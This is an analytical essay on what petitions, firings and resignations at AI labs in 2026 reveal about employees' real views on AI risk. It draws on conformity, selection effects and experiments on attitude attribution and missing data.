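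Anthropic had taken this position before its staff signed the statement. In June it argued in published research that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI's acceleration, and the signers wrote almost the same words in July. Anthropic employees who signed may well have meant it, and some may have worked on the June research, but the signature alone is weak evidence of independence because their employer had already published the same view.

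The timing counts somewhat against conformity as the main explanation. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* places the companies' endorsements after the statement went online, so many people signed without an official signal that it was safe. If many others had been waiting for one, signatures should have jumped once it came. The total rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,224 the next, by thezvi's count, and to 1,324 in early August, according to Willison, a blogger who writes about AI. That 17 percent increase in five days is modest for a statement that had just been in the news around the world. However, executives may have told their staff privately that they approved, and people who had already turned down a request to sign may not have wanted to reconsider.

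Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opinion piece, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), in the Wall Street Journal on the same day. Fortune (2026) placed it at "the other end of the spectrum" from the statement, but it was not written as a reply. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that he argued against concentrating control of AI in a few institutions and for giving everyone access to it, while accepting that governments should coordinate on dangers such as biological weapons. Someone could agree with all of this and still want the option to slow down. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed partly out of concern about concentrated control, writing that a mechanism invented in a crisis was more likely to let one actor "own the future."

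Zuckerberg's opposition became clear two weeks later, when he wrote in an essay covered by Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that any policy that slows American model releases, "even by a month," could put American leadership at risk. Meta's first 62 signers could not have read this when they signed, though they probably knew roughly what he thought. Their signatures are better evidence of independence than those at Anthropic, but they would be stronger evidence if Zuckerberg had told staff in advance that he opposed the statement.

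Meta's signers also included its chief scientist, a vice president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk, so a junior researcher could feel that their own managers approved even if Zuckerberg did not. About a third of the named signers from Meta listed jobs in safety, security or evaluation. People who chose those jobs were probably already more worried than their colleagues, which is self-selection within the company.

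Signers could add a comment, and how often they did suggests that those at Meta felt strongly. In akrolsmir's copy, about one in five of Meta's signers commented under their own name, compared with about one in twenty at Anthropic and OpenAI. Plausibly, many people at Anthropic signed without much thought because signing was easy and popular there, while at Meta only people who cared a lot signed. One Meta commenter ended by saying that he did not speak for the company.

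### The difference between an option and a stop

In a 2025 debate on LessWrong about whether safety researchers at AI companies should speak out publicly, one commenter doubted that even 50 lab employees would say they wanted everyone to stop. A year later, more than a thousand signed a public statement about slowing AI. That doesn't prove the commenter wrong, because the statement was much milder than a call for everyone to stop.

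The organizers wrote a text that many people could accept. thezvi, who strongly supported the statement, praised it for separating preparation from action, for using the word "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown," and for leaving the worst dangers vague. Soares criticized that vagueness and thought the signers should have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." thezvi agreed that this wording was better but expected that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. That would mean he and the doubtful commenter broadly agree about lab employees.

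The comments give some idea of how many signers wanted more than the text asked for. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development." Only a handful of the 70 comments go this far, and others lean the opposite way. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed so that any attempt would be well planned. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

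A handful is well short of 50, but nobody asked the signers whether they wanted everyone to stop, and most left no comment. The 2025 doubt could be right because few employees want everyone to stop, or because many do but won't say so. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, citing the Axios interviews, that by November 2026 some insiders wanted all training of new models halted. They spoke anonymously, which fits the idea that employees hide their strongest views the most, although four months of new models may also have changed some minds.

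Organizers could test this by offering several statements of increasing strength and letting people sign each one by name, anonymously or not at all. The statements might be:

1. Governments should prepare tools for slowing AI development.
2. All leading companies should slow down within a year if their competitors do too.
3. All leading companies should stop training more powerful models now.

Suppose 500 people at a lab sign the mildest statement, 100 of them anonymously, and 60 sign the strongest, 45 of them anonymously. The anonymous share would rise from 20 to 75 percent, even though the company and the form are the same. General shyness couldn't explain the rise, because shy people would hide their names on both statements. If the share stayed at 20 percent, the strongest statement would more likely have few signatures because few staff agree with it.

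### Common knowledge

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave an unusual reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private conversations can't easily create common knowledge. An engineer might learn over lunch that three teammates are worried, but not whether the rest of the company is, or whether those three realize how many others agree with them. When the list of signatories is public, everyone learns who signed at the same time and can see that their colleagues have read it too.

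Schulman's reason makes sense only if people did not already know how much they agreed. The extreme case is pluralistic ignorance, in which worried employees keep quiet partly because everyone else does. The organizers of the February letter made a similar argument, writing that the Pentagon was trying to divide Google and OpenAI and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

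Anonymous signatures help with this problem because employees who read the letter can see that a verified colleague agrees. They help less with organizing afterwards, since nobody knows whom to talk to.

No one seems to have measured whether lab staff misjudged each other's views. A researcher would have had to ask employees beforehand whether they would sign and what share of their colleagues would. If 40 percent of a lab said yes but the average guess was 15 percent, that would be pluralistic ignorance. Outsiders were surprised. thezvi took the number of signatures as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought, and Kokotajlo became more optimistic partly because of the statement. But lab staff may already have known how much support there was.

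The growth of the two letters is a weak substitute for that survey. In Kuran's theory, people who have been hiding a view come forward once they see that others share it, so a letter should grow quickly after the first names appear. The February letter did, going from just over 200 signatures when Axios first reported on it to nearly 900 by March 10 (Fortune, 2026). The July statement grew by only 17 percent in its first five days. Hidden agreement may therefore have mattered more in February, when signing was riskier. But news also takes longer to spread through a company as large as Google. And the July organizers had collected more than a thousand signatures by the end of publication day, so a similar burst could have gone unseen.

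A successful petition can also lead employees to overestimate support for a slowdown that they might have underestimated before. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States and China, and at every lab, realize that the others "also think we need to slow this down." But Jeremy Hadfield, who signed the same statement, did not think the current pace was dangerous, and other signers supported only having the option to slow down. An employee who counts all 1,134 signatures as votes for slowing down now will therefore overestimate how many colleagues want that.

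### The letter nearly everyone at OpenAI signed

The best-known staff letter in the industry is from November 2023. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on a Friday, and by the following week about 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed it, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within days.

Many of the 91 percent who signed may have done so out of conviction, since the board had explained very little about why it fired Altman. But loyalty to him would have produced the same result. So would money, because a planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in danger if the company fell apart. Peer pressure could also explain it, as each new name made those still missing more noticeable. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman only days earlier, also signed, and his signature is hard to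 take as a settled private opinion.

Fear had opposite effects on this letter and on Pacing the Frontier. Nervous employees could avoid standing out by signing the 2023 letter, which 91 percent of staff signed, and by not signing Pacing the Frontier, which only about 3 percent of OpenAI's staff signed. The 2023 total therefore probably overstates how many employees sincerely supported the demand, while the 2026 total at OpenAI probably understates how many agreed with the request.

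The letter might still have been informative if someone had recorded when each person signed and how many shares they held. Suppose two colleagues did the same job and joined a few months apart, but only one had shares to sell. If the one with shares usually signed first across many such pairs, money would have mattered. If people mostly signed within minutes of their own team leader, that would suggest loyalty or pressure. Because nearly everyone had signed by the end, we can't tell these motives apart from the final list of names alone.

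### When the company moves toward its staff

The letters were part of a wider run of staff campaigns in 2026. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who clashed with company strategy and sometimes changed it. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

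If that account is right, agreement between a lab and its staff can rise for reasons other than self-selection, persuasion or silence. Suppose a company opposes a safety bill that 70 percent of its employees support, so only 30 percent agree with the company. If it then changes its position to keep its researchers happy, agreement rises to 70 percent, although nobody has joined, left, been persuaded or kept quiet. An outsider who sees only the second figure might attribute it to hiring people who already agreed, or to fear of dissenting. Anyone comparing agreement over time should therefore ask employees about a fixed proposal, such as the bill, and record separately when the company's position changed.

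It is less clear how much the researchers achieved. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents. Because some regulation seemed inevitable, the companies wanted to shape it in their favor. OpenAI might have supported the same bills without pressure from its staff. The campaigners are also few and highly paid, and a company that gives in to them may be moving toward the views of its most sought-after scientists without knowing what the rest of its staff think.

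Some of the campaigns show independence from management. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a legal brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the government. At the time, according to Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies," and Altman was criticizing Anthropic in return. Conformity doesn't explain well why OpenAI employees would support a competitor under those conditions, though sympathy between researchers who have worked together at several labs might.

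For Pacing the Frontier, it is harder to tell who influenced whom. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, with coining the term "pacing" and puts the eventual number of OpenAI signers at 394. OpenAI's official response used the same word, which suggests that the company picked up an idea from its staff. But in June Anthropic had published almost the same phrase as the statement's, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Dated drafts and internal messages would show whether employees or executives argued for the idea first at each company. Without them, the signatures of a chief executive and hundreds of employees could mean that staff followed their leader, that the leader followed staff, or that both reacted to the same news.

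## Firings, resignations and employment contracts

Companies rarely publish the drafts and messages that would show who influenced whom, so much of the public argument about what AI staff think rests on a few cases. A single firing or resignation can prove that something happens at a lab, but not how often it happens or what the colleagues who stayed and said nothing were thinking.

### What it costs to speak

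Resignations ought to provide good evidence about whether employees hold back criticism, because people who have left no longer have a boss to fear. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts largely suppressed this evidence. The company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, threatened the equity of those who refused, and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. An outsider who noticed that few former employees criticized OpenAI couldn't tell whether the rest were content or had signed such a contract.

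OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. This was close to an experiment, because it made speaking less risky for people whose opinions had presumably not changed. The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had little to report.

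Labs have good reason to keep some confidentiality rules, because a competitor could save years of work by learning how a model was built. But if the rules stop an employee from sharing the test result behind an opinion, the opinion is easy to dismiss.

Whistleblower law protects AI lab employees only in limited cases. California limits contracts that stop workers from disclosing conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, but building a dangerous AI model is mostly legal. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They must report it to the authorities or to someone at the company with power over the problem, so the law does not cover a post on X.

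### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the firings on October 1, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures."

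A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an account on X:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside organization investigating the hack. He had been METR's technical contact and replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter states that board members and executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
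- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking to the news site The Information, which had reported on a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, an employee could have broken a rule without knowing it existed.

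OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for dissent. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Huo that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

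Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what information was involved. Joshua Achiam, who left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made this point soon after the news broke. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging such a drastic step. He also thought OpenAI had disclosed too little. The company may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the details.

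Both accounts could be partly true. A company might enforce a real rule mainly against people whose outside contacts annoy it. Personnel records could show this if they listed employees who broke the same rule, had voiced no criticism, and received only a warning.

Earlier firings at OpenAI led to similar disputes. thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that the public details of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 came from Aschenbrenner. In February 2026, CNN (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false," according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

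Some critics would lose their jobs even at a company that never punished criticism, so several such cases are not necessarily a pattern. Suppose 300 of a lab's 3,000 employees have openly opposed some decision, and the lab fires 1 percent of its staff each year for ordinary misconduct. Of the 30 people fired each year, about three would be critics by chance. Newspapers would report those three dismissals but not the other 27. To show retaliation, a researcher would need to find that critics lose their jobs more often than colleagues in similar roles.

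### Whether disagreement had been safe before

Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of the firings, they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly," and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on outside experts. If that is right, fear of the company explains little of what its safety researchers said or left unsaid before October. Fear would then also not be the main reason that only a small share of OpenAI's staff signed the July petition.

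This is fairly good evidence against the idea that fear had long kept staff quiet, at least among safety researchers. These three had a grievance and might have been expected to say the company had always punished dissent, but they described the opposite. However, the claim also helps their defense, because it implies that their own conduct was normal. Wang's post on X fits the letter poorly. She wrote that they "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances," and anyone at OpenAI who believed that before October already had a reason to be careful.

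Several people who left earlier also remembered a less open company. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he complained that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on his published research. He also thought that people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype, which gave him a reason to leave apart from any restrictions.

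A third researcher, Tom Cunningham, left in 2025 amid similar complaints about the company's economic research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* includes OpenAI's denial and its claim to have expanded that research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects but must "take agency for the outcomes" because it builds AI as well as studying it. An employee could reasonably read this as a request to solve problems before publishing research on them.

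These accounts may all be accurate, because the earlier complaints were about publishing and the letter was mostly about debate inside the company and with trusted outside experts. A researcher could lose an argument over publishing a paper and still criticize the company's safety plan in a meeting. Outsiders would see neither the paper nor the criticism, so they would overestimate how much OpenAI's staff agreed. The accounts also cover different years. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, after Kokotajlo and Brundage had left.

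### The people who stayed

The firings alone don't establish a chilling effect, which depends on how the remaining staff react. The three researchers could be right about why they lost their jobs while their former colleagues go on arguing as before. OpenAI's explanation could also be right, and its staff could still fall silent because they don't believe it. The letter says that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak," but it gives no examples or numbers, and the people who wrote it no longer worked at OpenAI.

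Uncertainty about the reason probably makes employees afraid to speak about more subjects. If they knew exactly which rule the three had broken, they could follow it and speak freely about everything else. Suppose an engineer will receive $3 million in shares only if they stay, and thinks a critical post adds 2 percentage points to the chance of being fired. The post has an expected cost of $60,000. If an unexplained dismissal raises that estimate to 10 points, the expected cost becomes $300,000, even though the engineer's opinion and the company's rules haven't changed.

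The three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. In November, OpenAI instead announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, but these don't show whether individual researchers still feel free to call someone at METR with a question.

Public criticism of OpenAI also continued. On October 3, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of its launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough," according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Because Robinson was leaving, his essay is weak evidence about those who stayed. He may also have written it before the firings, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection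 between the two.

A better test would compare the change in OpenAI staff's behavior after October 1 with the change at another lab over the same months. Suppose OpenAI employees published an average of 40 posts a month criticizing their employer under their own names before the firings and 22 a month afterwards, while the figure at Anthropic fell from 50 to 45, or by 10 percent. If OpenAI's figure had also fallen by 10 percent, it would have been 36. The firings might therefore explain the shortfall of 14 posts a month, which is 39 percent of the expected number.

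Researchers could track at least three kinds of behavior this way:

| Behavior of OpenAI staff | Sign of chilling, compared with other labs | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Criticizing the company under their own names | A larger fall | OpenAI fixed some of what they were criticizing |
| Signing petitions anonymously | A larger rise in the anonymous share | The new petition is more controversial |
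| Starting projects with outside safety organizations | A larger fall | Official agreements replaced informal contacts, or new rules slowed approval |

The July petition provides a baseline for the second row. On its first day, 18 percent of OpenAI's 330 signers hid their names. If organizers circulated the same text again and 30 percent of a similar number of OpenAI signers hid their names, the increase would probably not be due to chance. The organizers should also check whether fewer employees signed, because frightened employees might not sign at all.

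The period just before the firings is a bad baseline by itself, because a resignation at Anthropic in September prompted employees of several labs to speak out. The number of critical posts would probably have fallen in October even without the firings. An average over many earlier months would reduce this problem.

Choosing a comparison lab is also difficult. Anthropic's employees read about the firings too, and some may hope to work for OpenAI one day. If they became more careful, the comparison would understate the chilling effect at OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and lawyers usually tell a company's staff to watch what they say around that time. If Anthropic's staff posted less for that reason, the comparison could hide a fall in posts caused by fear at OpenAI. Adding Google as a second comparison would help, since its shares have traded publicly for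 decades.

Even a clear drop in criticism could mean that staff were satisfied. A confidential survey could check this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey may help if its answers are dated and come from both before and after October 1, but the most useful test would compare companies, which the Initiative has promised not to do.

### Jacob Coxon's two statements

On July 28, 2026, Jacob Coxon and other Anthropic employees signed the petition for tools to pace AI. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." According to paddo's summary, he wrote in the same thread that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and that no private company should be launching the final stage of AI development from its Slack.

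The second statement is far stronger than the first. Coxon may have believed it all along and felt free to say it only when he left, or he may have changed his mind in between. Another possibility is that he disagreed with the labs from the start and eventually quit because of it.

He may have been holding back when he signed the July petition, since someone who wants a ban can sign a milder text. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he described similar behavior in others, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's direct testimony that public statements at the labs understate how dangerous staff think AI is.

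But Anthropic's employees could evidently discuss the danger in public. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that two current employees agreed with Coxon's post. Accusing one's employer of acting irresponsibly goes further, and Coxon did so only as he was leaving.

He could have had other reasons for waiting. Some people would feel like hypocrites if they denounced a company while taking its salary, and a resignation attracts more attention than a complaint. The Wall Street Journal quoted him in an exclusive published 18 minutes before his thread appeared, so he must have decided what to say while he was still an employee. His private and public views differed for at least that short period, but the timing looks more like planning than fear.

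There is also some support for the explanation that evidence changed his mind. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and the pressure to win. Huo reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision. OpenAI had disclosed the hack about a week before he signed the petition, so news of it can't explain why his two statements differ. But METR published a detailed report on the hack in late August, shortly before he resigned. If that public report changed his mind, outsiders could have learned as much from it as he did.

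He had little time to learn about Anthropic from the inside. He told Axios that he had been there for four months, while paddo mentions a report that he joined only in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. Four months is consistent with his statement that he left two months before his shares would have vested, since vesting takes six months. He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

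Those four months did not persuade him of Anthropic's case for racing. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he said could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, his colleagues' belief that a less responsible rival would win is partly motivated reasoning. The fear could also be reasonable, and he offered no way to tell how much of it was excessive.

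The AI researcher Ben Goertzel supports the third explanation, that Coxon was a dissenter all along. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to an organized group of like-minded people before he worked at either lab. Goertzel is a hostile critic who sees the resignation as part of a media campaign, but anything Coxon wrote before joining OpenAI could confirm or refute this claim about his earlier views.

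If Goertzel is right, Coxon did not learn that AI is dangerous from working at the labs. That would not explain why he spent three years training AI models and then stopped. He may always have thought AI was dangerous but believed for a while that working on it was justified. Self-selection would then explain his view of the danger, and a change of mind would explain his view of whether the labs should keep building. Asking him when he adopted each view would be more useful than asking when he became worried.

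paddo reports that Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, replied that Coxon's account was broadly accurate, and that two OpenAI safety employees wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. thezvi called this a preference cascade. In Kuran's theory, that is the process by which people reveal hidden opinions once others have.

That description fits some of the replies better than others. A cascade requires people to have been hiding their views, and Anthropic's leaders had warned of the danger for years, so its researchers had little reason to hide their worries about it. The two OpenAI employees fit the description better, because they asked for more than the July petition did. But if they had written the same thing in June, Coxon's resignation only brought them a larger audience, and their old posts would show whether they had.

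### Cases that nobody hears about

All of these cases became known because somebody spoke. Suppose 200 people at a lab privately think it should stop building AI. Of these, 150 stay and keep quiet, 40 leave without explanation, and 10 resign and publicly say why. An outsider who studies only those 10 might conclude that people who disagree with the lab usually quit and say why, even though 95 percent of them did not.

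The number of public cases is also a poor measure of fear, because a lab where everyone is too frightened to speak would produce none. OpenAI's long list of public departures may therefore partly reflect how willing its former employees are to talk.

The people who speak publicly also differ from those who don't in what they stand to lose. Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares to protect. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he wrote made him one of its longest-serving employees, and had probably received much of his equity. 爱范儿 quotes a commenter who summed up Robinson's essay as "I've made enough money in AI, and now I can say whatever I like." Someone in their second year, with most of a large award still to come, has more reason than either of them to stay and keep quiet, so such people are probably underrepresented among public critics.

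Some departures also get far more public attention than others. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Many people may therefore get their idea of what a departing researcher believes from Coxon alone. Robinson's complaint was different and harder to turn into a headline. According to Bot Mutiny, he argued that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures grow as AI systems become more capable.

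Journalists and researchers could correct some of this by choosing whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. They could use public career profiles to list everyone who has left a lab in the past two years, pick 100 at random, and ask each of them confidentially why they left and whether they had ever told anyone. If 60 replied, and 15 had left mainly over safety but only 2 had said so publicly, the public record would be missing 13 of the 15 safety-related departures even among respondents.

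## Experiments on how outsiders judge what employees say

Few outsiders ever see a random sample of a lab's former staff. A senator or a newspaper reader mostly sees posts, petitions and resignation letters, and seldom learns what the writers believed when they joined the lab or what they would say in private.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, politicians were drawing firm conclusions from what AI staff had said, even though missing data should leave people unsure. Several experiments by psychologists and economists suggest why people become so confident. None used statements by AI employees, and many participants were students, so the results apply here only if people judge lab staff much as they judge other strangers.

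### Taking a dictated opinion as sincere

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read an exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate what its writer really thought. The answer either defended or attacked Castro. They told some readers that the writer had chosen which side to take, and told others that the course instructor had assigned it. A second experiment, with 97 students, used a debate speech for which the team's advisor sometimes chose the side. The table shows readers' average estimates, from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro).

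| Text | Writer chose the side | Someone else chose the side |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer for Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Exam answer against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech for Castro | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Debate speech against Castro | 22.9 | 23.7 |

When writers chose freely, the estimates for the two exam answers were 42 points apart. When the instructor chose, they were still 21 points apart, although a dictated essay reveals little about its writer. The gap in the debate experiment also fell by only about half, from 35 points to 18. Readers understood that a debater told to defend Castro had little choice, rating his freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

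Some of this could be reasonable, because students who write fluently in Castro's defense may know the arguments because they sympathize with them. Jones and Harris therefore ran a third experiment, in which 125 students heard recorded speeches about racial segregation. The speakers had apparently received a list of ready-made arguments, but listeners still tended to think the speakers believed what they said. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a teaching page, reports that researchers using this method reproduced the effect for more than 30 years and that it did not depend on the topic being Castro.

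An employee who praises a product launch is in a similar position to the debater, except that nobody has told the audience about any instructions. If readers partly believe a speaker is sincere even when they know somebody dictated the opinion, they will probably believe it more when a company merely expects the opinion. They would then mistake silence and politeness for agreement.

Readers can also miss dissent. In the debate experiment, some read a balanced speech by a debater who had been ordered to attack Castro. They placed this debater at about 40, roughly level with one who had defended Castro on orders. Jones and Harris thought readers were again giving too little weight to the orders, since departing from orders reveals more than obeying them. By the same reasoning, a lukewarm post from an employee whose colleagues are all celebrating may be a stronger sign of disagreement than it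 looks.

Readers judged the debate speeches against Castro almost the same way whether or not the debater had been free to choose a side. Most American students opposed Castro, so readers had little reason to wonder whether the debater meant it. Likewise, someone who assumes that everyone at a lab joined because they believe in it may never ask whether a supportive employee felt free to say anything else.

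### Forgetting who is missing

Readers also have to remember the employees they never hear from. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied this problem with numbers. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had picked, but hid some or all of those on the other side. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on the instructions.

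In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who had guessed "above 100" saw only the first four, which average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers averaged 70, so the best estimate was 110. The 74 people who faced this problem answered 119 on average. A control group of 38, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, answered 110 on average.

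Few people made a consistent partial correction. For 60 percent of participants, the most common type of answer was either exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers completely. Feedback on six practice tasks did not help. A short on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong evidence of this kind of neglect in an investment game where people learned from other people's results.

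Readers make this mistake when they conclude from five resignation letters that a lab's staff are in revolt, or from five cheerful launch-day posts that everyone is happy. Their problem is harder than the one Enke's participants faced, because nobody has told them the rule that determines which employees they hear from. They also get no feedback, since staff opinion at the labs remains unknown.

The reminder's effect is encouraging because a journalist could easily provide one. An article about a petition could say how many employees didn't sign it, and an article about a resignation could say how many others left that year without giving a reason.

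### Correcting for pressure by the wrong amount

A reader who remembers that employees may be shading their opinions still has to judge which ones are, and by how much. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, studied this problem at two University of California campuses. In three waves, 1,699 students rated how much they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some were promised anonymity. The others read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, along with a hint that their names were on file.

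Students who expected an audience gave answers closer to the view more acceptable on campus. In Braghieri's 2021 draft, based on the first 320 students, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations. It shrank to about 0.13 when Braghieri combined all three waves. For each statement used in all three waves, the difference was no more than about a third of a point on the scale.

Public answers were still much less informative. A statistical model given the anonymous answers of one Democrat and one student who was not a Democrat would pick out the Democrat 82 percent of the time. With their public answers, it would do so 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, Orlando puts the overall loss of information at 30 to 50 percent.

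Such a small average shift can have this effect because some students shaded their answers more than others. If everyone had added one point, a listener could subtract it. But independents and Republicans shaded more than Democrats did, so a student who publicly answered 8 might privately have thought 8 or 5. Lab employees also differ in how much they shade what they say. If a famous researcher and a second-year engineer still waiting for most of their shares posted the same sentence, it would be better evidence of what the researcher thinks than of what the engineer thinks.

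Braghieri then asked 656 other students to guess the answers, to test how well an audience could account for the pressure. Under the registered plan, half would start with the anonymous answers and half with the public ones, before any of them knew there were two versions. At that stage, according to Orlando, they tended to take public statements as authentic. Later, when they saw the public answers and had to estimate the private average, they overestimated how much their peers had altered their answers in public.

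An earlier group of students, who had seen two worked examples, did not systematically overestimate the shading. But most of them didn't realize that political affiliation was what mattered, and many wrongly expected white students and men to shade the most. In *Inference from Biased Polls*, Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) similarly found that people were reasonably skeptical of others' flattering claims about what they would do, but that their skepticism did not match the direction or size of the exaggeration.

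A reader who learns about OpenAI's old exit contracts might therefore go from believing everything its staff say to believing none of it. This is a poor correction because the reader then discounts criticism of the company as heavily as praise, even though the pressure on employees mostly discourages criticism.

### Three readings of the same warnings

Outsiders can also have a stake in which explanation is right. Jones and Harris noticed that when a writer had defended Castro on orders, readers' guesses about the writer's views tended to follow the readers' own opinions of Castro. This finding comes from groups of only 10 and 7 people, and the pattern disappeared among readers who had first written a dictated speech themselves. But it makes sense that people rely on their own views when the evidence is ambiguous, as statements by AI staff usually are.

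People interpreted the September warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks in at least three ways.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives': former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (2026) reports that some skeptics see AI companies' talk of danger as marketing meant to make their products seem all-powerful. The best argument for this view is that a frontier lab's value depends on how powerful people expect its models to become. Coxon's warning that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" would also impress an investor. Even if nobody is lying, a company could benefit from its employees' sincere fears and see no reason to discourage them.

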